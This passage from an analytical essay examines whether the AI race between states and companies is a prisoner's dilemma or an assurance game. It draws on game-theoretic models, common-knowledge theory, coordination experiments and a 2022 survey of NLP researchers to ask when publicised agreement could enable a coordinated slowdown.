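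A gap in capability can produce a less symmetrical result, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. The leader pauses because it fears catastrophe, and the laggard uses the pause to overtake. Trust can't solve this, because the laggard wants the leader to pause.

Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited, but argue that it is growing because governments and the public have become more worried about losing control of AI. They cite open letters, polls and the new national AI safety institutes, which are weak evidence of what a government would give up to avoid losing control. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. In the model, the cost is also known and the same for both sides. Suppose that, in the evenly matched example, leaders in Washington put it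 at 5 and leaders in Beijing at 1. Both would prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but Beijing would race even if it were sure that Washington would pause.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue more confidently that the race is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. They accept the racers' own assumptions that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. On these assumptions, they argue, a rival might go to war to stop a state from building superintelligence. A state that succeeded could lose control of a system able to defeat a superpower, and even a controlled system would give a few people at home enough power to end democracy. Given these dangers, neither the United States nor China should want superintelligence if it believed the other would abstain.

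Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for joint racing and 0 for restraining alone (reading their table with the column player's payoff first, as their argument requires). These give a threshold of 1/9, so a state should restrain itself if it is more than about 11% confident that its rival will do the same. This low threshold depends on joint racing being almost as bad as falling under a rival's power. If d, the payoff for restraining alone, were −30, the threshold would be 79%.

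In another of their examples, the decision to build superintelligence depends on a guess about the rival. American leaders see a 10% risk of losing control if they build it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. They regard Chinese superintelligence as just as disastrous as losing control, so they build. If they lowered the 20% estimate to 5%, the same reasoning would lead them to wait.

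Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs a = 3, b = 4, c = 2 and d = 0. They lower c to 1 because racing is more dangerous than its supporters admit, and b to 3 because the winner may not achieve dominance. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. With a and b equal, however, the threshold is 1, so a state would have to be certain that its rival will not race just to be indifferent between restraint and racing. Their case for restraint therefore also depends on their next two arguments, that cooperation has further benefits and that a state can influence whether its rival races.

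In a later paper, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe three dangers for a country that races: its rival may overtake it, the race may start a war, and humans may lose control of AI. The danger of being overtaken lowers c. The danger of a war to stop the leader lowers b as well, because the leader would be the one attacked. Loss of control lowers both. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would start a war over data centres while its leaders still regard superintelligence as science fiction. The same complacency would make those leaders underrate the risk of losing control, so they may think b is higher than it is.

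Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, named their report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, after the pessimistic game. According to Roussel and colleagues, however, the report's model combines the two views and accounts for what states believe about the costs and about when AGI will arrive.

### Companies that care only about profit

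States might restrain themselves to survive, but it is harder to see why a company would. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that care only about their own profits. Each firm can change its speed of development at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

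Fudenberg and Koh measure the danger of racing by the effective hazard, which is roughly the rate at which disaster threatens firms that race. If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing, which here means developing only as fast as safety allows. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium but permanent racing by both firms is not. Between these values, both are equilibria.

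In one of their examples, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the middle range runs from 0.5 to 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. Two evenly matched firms are each worth 0.40 per unit of their initial profit if they pace forever, and 0.345 if they race forever. But a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival never does is worth 0.340, slightly less than if it had raced from the start. Executives of such firms could rationally want a slower pace and still decline to go first.

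An earlier paper by the same economists, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), includes an equilibrium in which both firms race forever. Neither firm ever stops, so neither receives the signal that might have led it to reconsider.

Faster progress in safety research and greater patience both widen the range of conditions in which pacing can work. Patience matters because the risk grows as the race goes on, and a firm that needs to impress investors this quarter will give that growing risk little weight. Fudenberg and Koh leave out any concern executives have for the rest of humanity. Including it would make pacing easier to sustain.

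### Reasons to think that restraint would fail

Commercial pressure can make b larger than a. Grace observed in *Time* that whether Meta beats Microsoft may not matter to most of us, but matters a great deal to researchers and investors chasing fame and fortune. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. An executive in that position could know that pursuing AGI was a bad bet and that every competitor agreed, and still gain nothing from knowing it. The model does allow for remedies such as commitment devices, which change a firm's incentives as well as its beliefs.

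A large enough prize for finishing first has the same effect on states. Tan's *The Suicide Region* models how the United States and China could accelerate while acknowledging that the result might be catastrophic. A commentary published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, uses the same phrase for a situation in which both governments know the technology is unsafe but fear even more that the other will get it first. That fear only makes c greater than d, which fits an assurance game. The commentary's stronger argument is that the whole world shares the risk of extinction but only the winner enjoys supremacy. If supremacy is valuable enough, b exceeds a, and each government would race even if it trusted the other to hold back.

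The size of the prize depends on how suddenly AI improves. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives electricity as an example of a technology that wasn't a race. Edison got rich from it, but every developed country has it today. The essay makes an exception for a sudden takeoff, in which an AI system improves itself so quickly that a rival six months behind falls centuries behind overnight. Such a takeoff would make the prize largest, but it would also raise the risk that the winner couldn't control the system, because nobody would have time to correct its goals between one stage and the next. If progress is slower, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add, competitors could steal a leader's model or sabotage its data centres before the lead became decisive.

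China is behind, which creates a separate problem. Leaders who shared the Huxiu commentator's fear of never catching up would treat an American pause as an opportunity, as the laggard does in Subversion. *On Inevitability* replies that Chinese leaders can understand a catastrophe as well as anyone, and that neither country has an interest in destroying itself. This is a good reason to expect them to want to avoid a disaster, but they might still think one is less likely than Americans do.

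Finally, a rival that promised to restrain itself might cheat. Ash thought that any treaty would be nearly impossible to enforce. Katzke and Futerman answer that verification need not be perfect in an assurance game, because a state doesn't want to cheat unless it suspects the other is cheating. Inspectors only have to keep each side's confidence above the threshold. Satellites could spot the huge data centres that a superintelligence project would require, though Katzke and Futerman concede that better algorithms or computing spread over many sites could make the work easier to hide. They also discuss research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that states often reject arms control because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance would expose other military secrets.

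Suppose a firm's progress stays hidden until it releases a product. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that breaks an agreement to pace can then build a lead before its rival finds out, and a longer delay in detection allows a larger lead. In part of the middle range, pacing survives only if that delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest putting outside evaluators inside the labs to shorten it.

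Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman reached almost the opposite conclusion, that information about rivals' capabilities increases the danger. The results differ because teams in their model choose a level of safety only once, so a team that learns the race is close can respond only by choosing less safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep adjusting, so a firm that knows its rival is watching has a reason to keep to the agreed pace.

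### Does talk of a race cause one?

Some writers blame the race partly on the way people talk about it. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, wrote that American rhetoric creates "a self-fulfilling prophecy of competition". AI companies, hoping to win public investment and avoid unwelcome regulation, tell officials in Washington that whichever country leads in AI will dominate the others. Chinese leaders hear this too, and if they believe it, they have reason to catch up at any cost or to disrupt the supply of advanced chips. Either response would strengthen the American case for speed.

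Talk of a race may also affect domestic policy by making safeguards seem incompatible with winning. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for governments giving up safety oversight because they believe they must do so to win. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, after supporters warned that America would otherwise lose to China. Abiri argues that giving up oversight gains a country very little, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.

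*On Inevitability* describes how a belief that superintelligence is bound to arrive affects three groups. Executives conclude that they must build it first, and security officials conclude that they must beat China. Safety researchers look for ways to make it go well and never consider preventing it. The safety researchers matter most for premise 3 of the four-premise argument, that misjudging others keeps worried people from acting. They are already worried, and on this account fatalism determines which remedies they think are worth trying.

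The evidence that rhetoric causes racing is much weaker than the evidence that people use it to justify racing. Abiri documents companies and officials invoking China when they oppose regulation, but they might have opposed it anyway and chosen the most effective argument. Even that argument did not always work, since the moratorium never became law. Competition can also produce the rhetoric, because executives who are already racing need a justification to give legislators.

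Werner's examples of Chinese reactions have a similar weakness. China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, which are used to make chips, and in May 2024 announced a $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry. By Werner's own account, these steps were responses to American export controls, which would have hurt Chinese companies whatever language Washington used to describe them. The fund was also the third of its kind in about a decade, so China was investing this way long before the recent talk of an AI race.

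Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they note that Washington has loosened its own restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". If that is right, Americans who say China will never stop are mistaken about what China is doing now. But it also suggests that several years of American race talk have not yet provoked the Chinese race that Werner feared. Rendall and colleagues present that outcome as a future danger.

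Better evidence on whether belief in the race keeps it going would come from Chinese policy documents that cite American statements as a reason for spending more. It could also come from an experiment that described AI development as a race to a randomly chosen group of officials, then compared their support for a joint slowdown with that of other officials. Polls on how inevitable people think the race is cannot settle the question, since people may call it inevitable only because they can see it happening.

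In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players compete in an artificial race. The unsafe choice earns more points in every round whatever the other player does, but it carries a risk of disaster that builds up over the game. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each. Two who are always unsafe can expect 68 multiplied by the probability of avoiding disaster, so they do worse once the probability of disaster exceeds about 13%. Falling behind drove players towards unsafe development. Politicians and executives often warn that their side is about to fall behind in the AI race, and the warning might have a similar effect even when it is false. The comparison is imperfect, because players who can see the score know that they are behind, while officials have to decide whether to believe it.

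## How common knowledge turns private agreement into joint action

A survey showing that two labs both prefer joint restraint may not stop them racing, because each can doubt that the other has read it. Even if both have read it, each can doubt that the other knows they both have. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Common knowledge therefore removes all these doubts. Premise 4, that revealing the agreement would make coordination possible, depends on how close to common knowledge a group must get before its members will act.

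### From one person's knowledge to everyone's

Suppose an outside body surveys a lab, finds that 70% of staff are worried about the pace, and emails the result to each employee separately. Ana, who used to think her colleagues were calm, now knows that most of them are worried. Ben already knew, but Ana doesn't know that he knows. If she passes his desk and sees the email on his screen, she finds out. If Ben notices her reflection in the screen, he knows that she knows that he knows, but she doesn't know that he saw her.

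Philosophers call a fact mutual knowledge when everyone in a group knows it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001). It is second-level mutual knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, third-level if everyone knows that too, and so on. Common knowledge is mutual knowledge at every level. If the head of the lab reads out the 70% figure at a meeting of the whole staff, it becomes common knowledge for Ana and Ben at once, without their having to learn each level separately.

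People can have common knowledge without thinking infinitely many thoughts. The American philosopher David Lewis, who introduced the term in his 1969 book *Convention*, argued that they need only have a reason to believe each level, and that one public event can supply all the reasons. The announcement gives everyone at the meeting reason to believe that it took place, that the others have reason to believe this too, and that 70% are worried. If the staff know that they all reason alike, every further level follows, whether or not anybody works it out. In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann gave a mathematical definition that also avoids the endless list. Roughly, a fact is common knowledge if it follows from something that has happened and that everyone is bound to know about whenever it happens.

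Lewis later regretted the word "knowledge", because he had defined a kind of shared belief, which could be false. The companies in an industry could share a false belief of this kind, that their rivals will never stop, and they would coordinate on it as readily as on a true one.

### Announcing what everyone can already see

A public announcement can change what people do even if they already know the fact it states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a barbecue version of a puzzle that the mathematician J. E. Littlewood published in 1953. Some of the diners have sauce on their faces, and each can see every face but her own. The cook announces that at least one person is messy, and says he will keep ringing a bell until every messy diner has wiped her face.

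If only Cathy is messy, she sees nothing but clean faces and reaches for a napkin at the first ring. If Cathy and Mark are both messy, each waits for the other to react. When Mark doesn't react at the first ring, Cathy works out that he must also see a messy face, which can only be hers. Mark reasons the same way, and both wipe their faces at the second ring. Three messy diners wipe theirs at the third ring, and so on.

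When two diners are messy, the cook's announcement adds information even though everyone could already see at least one messy face. Before he spoke, Cathy could not be sure that Mark knew anyone was messy, because if her own face was clean, he saw no messy faces. With three messy diners, the uncertainty is one level higher. Everyone knows that somebody is messy, and everyone knows that everyone knows it, but Cathy cannot be sure that Mark knows that Jennifer knows it. The announcement removes the uncertainty at whatever level it occurs.

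In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the American political scientist Michael Chwe used common knowledge to explain public ceremonies. A spectator at a coronation learns mainly that thousands of other people are watching and can see one another watching, so she can expect them to treat the new king as king. Chwe offered a similar explanation for inward-facing circular meeting places, where everyone can check that everyone else is paying attention. It also fits the advertisements shown during the Super Bowl, the American football final, because many of them are for products that people want more when others have them too.

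*Beyond unison*, a 2026 paper on making music together, restates Chwe's argument and distinguishes three conditions. Information is publicly available when everyone present could perceive it, mutually recognised when each person knows that the others perceived it, and common knowledge when each person also knows that the others know this, and so on through every level. An open letter on a website is available to every employee of a frontier lab, but an employee who reads it at home can't tell which of her colleagues have read it or whether they would expect her to have read it.

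Publicity strengthens whatever expectation it spreads, including a bad one. In 2022, cryptocurrency exchanges ran Super Bowl advertisements that warned viewers not to miss out but mentioned no advantage of cryptocurrency. Next Big Idea Club's *From Game Theory to Gossip* describes them as an attempt to create a shared expectation of rising prices. A televised statement that no rival in the AI race will ever slow down can likewise create a shared expectation that none will.

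### A long chain of private confirmations

Private messages can fail completely as a substitute for a public meeting between executives, even if they confirm each message until no reasonable doubt is left. The economist Ariel Rubinstein demonstrated this problem in 1989 with players who used electronic mail. *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) explains it with two generals, here called North and South.

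The generals are camped on separate hills above an enemy. If the enemy is unprepared and both attack, they win. North knows whether the enemy is prepared, but South doesn't. If the enemy is unprepared, North's computer emails South, South's computer automatically confirms, North's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the enemy is prepared and a 1% chance that any given message gets lost. A successful joint attack is worth 1 to each general, and staying put is worth 0. A general who attacks alone, or attacks a prepared enemy, loses 10. Attacking is worthwhile only if a general is at least 10/11, or about 91%, sure that the attack will succeed.

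If South receives nothing, either the enemy is prepared (probability 0.1) or North's first message got lost (probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009). The chance that the enemy is prepared is then 0.1/0.109, or about 92%, so South stays put.

Suppose North has sent her message and received no confirmation. Either her message got lost (0.01), or it arrived and South's confirmation got lost (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099). The chance that her message got lost is therefore 50.3%, and if it did, South is staying put. North can be at most 49.7% confident that South will attack. She needs to be 91% confident to attack herself, so she stays put as well, even though she knows the enemy is unprepared.

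If South has received her message but no reply to his confirmation, he faces the same calculation. There is a 50.3% chance that his confirmation was lost, in which case North will stay put. So South stays put too, and the same argument applies to every further message. Even after 17 messages have arrived, when each general knows that the enemy is unprepared, knows that the other knows, and so on through many levels, neither attacks. More reliable email would not help, because whenever the messages stop, a general's last message is still slightly more likely to have been lost than the reply to it.

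Rubinstein acknowledged that he would not expect real people to behave this way after 17 messages. The philosopher Harvey Lederman blames the assumption that both generals' perfect rationality is common knowledge. In his version of the email game, a player who thinks the other may be irrational enough to take the risk anyway can coordinate with them after a few messages. But *Faulty Communication* (Morris 2002) extends Rubinstein's result to larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all together. A lab where safety concerns come up only in separate team meetings has that structure.

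North and South can solve this problem simply by not confirming messages. Suppose North sends one message if the enemy is unprepared, and South never replies. North is 99% sure that South has received it. If she expects him to attack when he receives it, she has more than the 91% confidence she needs to attack, and South, once he has the message, can expect her to attack. When the enemy is unprepared, they attack together 99% of the time. Fewer messages work better because North doesn't expect a confirmation, so she doesn't take its absence as bad news. Both staying put is still a stable outcome, but attacking together when the message arrives is now stable too.

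Morris and Shin also consider messages that always arrive, but either instantly or after a short delay. The generals have no shared clock, and each loses heavily for every moment he attacks alone. Each therefore wants to wait until he is certain the other has started, so neither ever starts. Something similar could happen if every frontier lab offered, as Anthropic did in June 2026, to slow down if the others verifiably did so. Naming a date on which all of them would slow down together would avoid this problem.

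### Near-certainty can be enough

Accounting for the difference between one email and seventeen requires a measure of closeness to common knowledge other than the number of levels. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet supplied one in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (1989). *Common p-Belief* (Kajii and Morris, 1997) defines the idea level by level. At the first level, everyone gives the event a probability of at least p. At the second, everyone gives a probability of at least p to the first level holding, and so on. An event is common p-belief if every level holds. There are still infinitely many levels, but each allows some doubt.

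When North sends a single message and South receives it, the enemy's unpreparedness is common 99%-belief. If each side automatically confirms every message it receives, the enemy's unpreparedness never becomes even common 50%-belief, however many messages get through, because each new level of belief requires one more message to arrive.

Monderer and Samet's work implies that near-certainty can replace certainty in games with a limited number of players and choices. If an outcome is stable when the payoffs are common knowledge, and every player would lose by departing from it, then it is also stable when the payoffs are common p-belief, for some p below 1. The p required depends on what is at stake, and for the generals it is 91%. In the earlier assurance game, a lab would restrain itself if it thought its rival at least 50% likely to do the same, so joint restraint is possible if the labs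 have common 50%-belief that both have those payoffs. If restraining alone were disastrous, as in the version with a threshold of 77%, the labs would need common 77%-belief.

The result does not extend to choices along a continuous scale. Morris and Shin imagine the two generals in peacetime, meeting somewhere along a main street with an open-air bar at one end and a restaurant at the other. They want to meet at the bar when it is dry and at the restaurant when it is wet. One general lives in the town and sees the weather, while the other relies on a forecast that is right 99% of the time. On a dry day, the local general allows for the 1% chance that his friend has the wrong forecast, so he stands a little way from his friend's dry-day spot, towards the wet-day one. He does the reverse on wet days, so his two spots are closer together than his friend's. But the friend reasons the same way,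 which puts his two spots closer together than the local general's. Both can be true only if each man has a single spot, so they must meet in the same place whatever the weather.

This suggests that labs trying to slow down would find it easier to coordinate on a choice between a few distinct options, such as whether to train a model above a stated size, than on a pace that each lab continuously adjusts to its own assessment of the danger.

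### What people do when they hear the loudspeaker

Lederman doubts that anyone ever has common knowledge. He imagines Alice and Bob looking at a toy sailboat whose mast is 300 cm tall. Eyesight is imprecise, so Alice can't rule out that the mast looks 299 cm tall to Bob. If it did, Bob couldn't rule out that it looked 298 cm tall to Alice. After 200 such steps, it is not common knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm, though both can plainly see that it is. Daniel Immerman replied that people often know of gaps in the range of possibilities, and that these gaps block the argument. If Alice and Bob knew that somebody had stolen every mast between 100 and 300 cm, the argument would fail at its first step.

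People treat public events differently from private messages. In *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (2014), Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker asked people to decide whether to take a risk that would pay off only if a partner took it too. They ran four experiments with 1,033 participants, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*.

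The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* describes one version. A baker can make hot dog buns, which pays off only if the butcher makes hot dogs, and the butcher does so only when the price is high enough. The researchers gave bakers one of four kinds of information:

- **Private knowledge:** a messenger told the baker the day's price but did not tell the butcher.
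- **Shared knowledge:** the messenger told both of them, but the butcher did not know that the baker knew.
- **Shared knowledge, one level deeper:** the butcher knew that the baker knew the price, but did not know that the baker knew that the butcher knew.
- **Common knowledge:** a loudspeaker announced the price to everyone.

The Association for Psychological Science reports that about 10% of the bakers with private knowledge made buns, compared with just under half of those with either kind of shared knowledge. Thomas and colleagues found that more people took the risk with common knowledge than with shared or private knowledge.

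Almost half the bakers in the shared-knowledge groups tried to coordinate, which counts against the strictest reading of the email game. On that reading, a perfectly logical baker who believed the butcher was equally logical would not make buns in either group, because the butcher could not be sure that she would make them. But coordination needs both partners, so if butchers were as willing as bakers and chose independently, fewer than a quarter of the pairs would have succeeded.

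These experiments left open whether people think about what others know or simply respond to conspicuous public signals. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, tested this by asking people what characters in a story believed. In one story, Edward is watering a shared garden when a car crashes in front of him. In the public version, his neighbour Sally is beside him. In the asymmetrical version, Sally's roommate tells her about the crash and that Edward saw it, but Edward doesn't know she has been told.

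Participants rated how certain they were that Edward had each of several thoughts, with up to six levels of knowledge about knowledge. In the public versions of the stories, average certainty was 88% for the event itself and 76%, 74% and 73% for thoughts with two, four and six levels. Certainty was much lower when the information was not public. De Freitas and colleagues then showed participants a sentence with 18 levels, which nobody could follow, and asked whether such a belief would be justified. In the public versions, 63% said it would, compared with 23% in the asymmetrical ones. In a second study, which used cartoons of two security guards watching a student spill coffee in a library, the figures were 90% when the guards could see each other and 18% when neither knew the other was looking.

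So people do seem to infer the higher levels when an event is public. They also infer them when they shouldn't, as those 23% and 18% did. Two of the researchers made this kind of mistake while designing the study, and the third caught it. An employee whose close friends all share her worry could likewise assume the whole lab knows about it, speak up, and find herself alone. The two studies were small, with 60 and 57 participants after exclusions, and they measured what participants attributed to fictional characters, not whether participants would risk anything themselves.

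Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, extends the theory in *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows* (2025) to political power, financial bubbles and unexpected revolutions. He also argues that people hint because polite euphemisms don't generate common knowledge the way blunt statements do. In support, De Freitas and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people were more likely to attribute many levels of knowledge to two speakers when one blurted something out than when he strongly implied it. If a manager says that the lab "takes safety very seriously" instead of "I think we should slow down", each listener may be sure of what she means but unsure whether the others took it the same way.

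### Thresholds in a large group

People in a large group differ in how many others they must expect to act before they will act too. In 1978 the American sociologist Mark Granovetter called this number a person's threshold. He imagined 100 people in a square who might riot, with participation thresholds from 0 to 99, one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window unprompted, the person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins in, the person with threshold 2 sees two and joins in, and soon all 100 are rioting.

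If somebody with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the instigator still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be second and the riot ends with one participant. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51. Granovetter remarked that a newspaper would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker. A survey of average attitudes at two labs could miss a difference like this, even though the difference might determine whether a single resignation led to many more.

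Timur Kuran, the economist who coined the term preference falsification, used thresholds to explain why revolutions surprise nearly everyone, including those who lead them. A person's threshold is how large a protest must be before she joins it, and it depends on what she privately wants and what she would risk by saying so. People who hide their opinions also hide their thresholds, so nobody can tell whether a small protest will spread. A government can look secure until shortly before it falls, as East Germany's did before the Leipzig demonstrations of 1989. Afterwards, people who had supported the old order have good reason to say they always opposed it, which makes the outcome look inevitable.

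Kuran's account is better at explaining such events afterwards than at predicting them. When a lab's staff are silent, they may be content, or a single resignation may be enough to set off an open revolt. Telling these cases apart would require evidence about what staff privately think and how much open dissent each would need to see before joining in.

Lütz and Wardil simulated what happens after the first person speaks. Everyone in a group of 20 starts out silent. Each member in turn either expresses her own inclination or imitates the group, and a parameter sets how strongly a few speakers influence the rest. An imitator who has heard one speaker has a 22% chance of speaking too when that influence is moderate, and a 74% chance when it is very strong. Speaking out spread only if this influence was strong and imitation was not too common. If nearly everyone imitated, hardly anyone was willing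 to go first, and eventually even those who had wanted to speak lost the inclination. Every new meeting began in silence, so members who had overcome it in one group faced it again in the next.

Granovetter's rioters can watch one another and join late. Often people have to commit before they see what others do, and then it matters who knows whose threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model of this by Chwe. Suppose that Ida, Joe, Kim and Lou will each speak up only if at least three of the four do. Ida and Kim each talk frankly with Joe and Lou, but Ida and Kim don't talk to each other, and neither do Joe and Lou. Each person therefore knows of three willing people, including themselves, which is enough, yet nobody speaks. Ida doesn't know Kim's threshold, and Kim might never be willing to speak. In that case Joe would know of only two willing people, himself and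 Ida, and would stay silent. Ida therefore can't rely on Joe or, for the same reason, on Lou.

If Ida is friends with Kim instead of Lou, there are still four friendships, but Ida, Joe and Kim now all talk to one another. Their willingness is common knowledge among the three, so they can speak up together. Lou, who now talks only to Kim, stays silent.

Close friendships form such triangles quickly, because friends of friends tend to be friends. In Chwe's model, these friendships work best when thresholds are low. When thresholds are high, small circles of friends are not enough, and acquaintances do better because they connect distant parts of the network sooner. A safety team may be close enough to write a joint memo, but a request for a coordinated slowdown needs people at several companies, who are more likely to be acquaintances.

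### A letter at a lab of 100 people

Suppose 60 of a lab's 100 employees would sign a letter calling for a coordinated slowdown if they expected at least 40 signatures, including their own. The other 40 employees would never sign. Each of the 60 expects only 20 signatures, so none of them signs. The lack of signatures then makes even 20 look like an overestimate.

A survey team that everyone trusts now tells a full staff meeting that 60 people would sign if at least 40 did. Each of the 60 can now expect 60 signatures, so they all sign, even though nobody has changed their mind about AI or become braver.

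It matters that the team announced the result at a meeting. If the team had emailed it privately and each supporter had guessed that only half of the others had read it, she would have expected about 30 signatures and would not have signed. To sign, she would have needed to think that at least two thirds of the 60 had read the email and would act on it, which they would do only if they thought the same about one another.

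If the 60 supporters each need 70 signatures, the survey ends the pluralistic ignorance by correcting their guess from 20 to 60, but 60 is still too few for anyone to sign. Mixed thresholds can have the same result. Suppose 30 of the supporters need 40 signatures and the other 30 need 70. Those who need 70 will not sign, because there are only 60 supporters. That leaves at most 30 signatures, too few for those who need 40, so nobody signs. A survey that reported only that 60% of staff supported a slowdown would not reveal this problem. It would also have to ask how many others must sign before each person will, which a conditional pledge states as part of the promise.

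Even in the favourable case, the survey makes 60 signatures possible but doesn't guarantee them. If each supporter expected the others to stay silent despite the survey, all of them would be right to stay silent. In his model, Chwe assumes that when several outcomes are stable, the one with the most participation occurs. Real staff might not expect that outcome, particularly if an earlier letter had failed.

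### Small doubts and public signals

Game theorists have asked which outcome to expect when several are stable. In 1993 Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme studied what they called global games, in which each player receives a slightly inaccurate private estimate of the payoffs. According to Morris and Shin, this arrangement has the same consequences as the generals' automatic confirmations.

In the earlier assurance game, a lab gets 10 if both labs restrain themselves, 7 if it races alone, 3 if both race and 0 if it restrains itself alone. Let x be an extra payoff from racing, whatever the rival does. x is positive if racing is more profitable than the labs had thought and negative if racing is more dangerous than they had thought. A lab should then restrain itself only if it thinks the probability that its rival will too is at least (3 + x)/6. It should always race if x is above 3 and always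 restrain itself if x is below −3. If x is common knowledge and lies between these values, joint restraint and joint racing are both stable.

Now suppose that each lab's estimate of x contains a small private error, and that it thinks its rival's estimate is as likely to be higher as lower. Any lab with an estimate above 3 will race. A lab with an estimate just below 3 thinks there is nearly a 50% chance that its rival's estimate is above 3, and so that its rival will race. It would restrain itself only if it were almost 100% confident that its rival would too, so it races. This lowers the estimate at which labs start to race, and the same argument applies just below the new level. The process stops at an estimate of 0, where a lab needs only 50% confidence in its rival's restraint. A matching argument works upwards from −3, so labs with estimates below 0 restrain themselves.

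If x is 1, for example, the required confidence is 67%. Joint restraint would be stable if x were common knowledge between the two labs, but they race if they have even tiny private doubts about it.

When labs are unsure of each other, each makes the choice that is better against a rival equally likely to race or hold back. This choice is cautious only in that it protects a lab from holding back while its rival races. If a lab would lose enough by holding back alone, the cautious choice is to race.

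With different payoffs, the same doubts can favour restraint. In the version of the lab game where joint racing is more dangerous, the threshold is 25%, so small doubts would lead both labs to hold back. Morris and Shin similarly change the generals' game so that a general also loses 10 when the other attacks alone, which lowers the confidence needed to attack from 91% to 48%. Joint attacks are then possible under any communication system, provided the enemy is very likely to be unprepared.

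Public information can also break the chain of private doubts, but people give it more weight than its accuracy warrants. In a 2002 paper, "Social Value of Public Information", Morris and Shin considered people who want both to be right and to act in line with others. Suppose each employee has a private impression of how many colleagues are worried and also sees an equally accurate published survey. Someone who only wanted to be right would give each half the weight. Someone who cares equally about being right and matching her colleagues would give the survey two thirds, because it also helps her predict what they will do. If the survey is 12 points too high, it pulls everyone up by 8 points. Because everyone shares this error, it doesn't cancel out across the staff as errors in private impressions tend to.

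Pessimistic statements also carry more weight when they are public. When Bessent said that the Chinese won't pause, an American executive learned his opinion and could also assume that her competitors had heard it. Even if she thought he was wrong about China, she had reason to expect her competitors to act as if he were right.

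## What surveys show about AI researchers

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey from May and June 2022 that asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, what they thought about their field and what they guessed their colleagues thought. The results are the most direct evidence on premise 2, that worried people underestimate how many others are worried, but they describe the field before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

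Philosophers had used this survey design first. Grace (2016), in *Metasurvey*, quoted their finding that the profession was wrong about which view was most popular on four of thirty questions. In a longer first version of the NLP paper, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) suggested that such errors might matter because a young researcher may avoid a topic she thinks important if she expects her colleagues not to value it. This is a small-scale version of premise 3, but they did not test it.

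### Views and guesses in 2022

Respondents read short statements and chose "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" or "disagree". They could decline to take a side, but there was no neutral answer. After each group of statements, they guessed what percentage of the field would agree or weakly agree with each one, choosing from five bands (0–20%, 20–40% and so on). To average the guesses, Michael and colleagues counted each band as its midpoint. "The field" meant the 6,323 people who had co-authored at least two papers at the main computational linguistics venues in the previous three years. Of these, 327 (about 5%) took part.

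| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |
| The field should draw more on other disciplines | 82% | 53% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% |
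| Automation by AI could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution | 73% | 57% |
| Understanding AGI, its benefits and its risks should be a significant priority | 58% | 56% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% | 37% |
| Governments should regulate NLP systems | 41% | 35% |

The biggest error was about scaling, which means running established methods with far more data and computing power. In 2022, 83% of the researchers surveyed doubted that scaling would be enough, but the average guess was that only 53% did. Michael and colleagues suspected that public discussion of the latest large models had misled researchers about opinion in their own field. Another large error was about benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. Nearly everyone thought the field cared too much about benchmarks, but the average guess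 of how many held that view was 23 percentage points too low.

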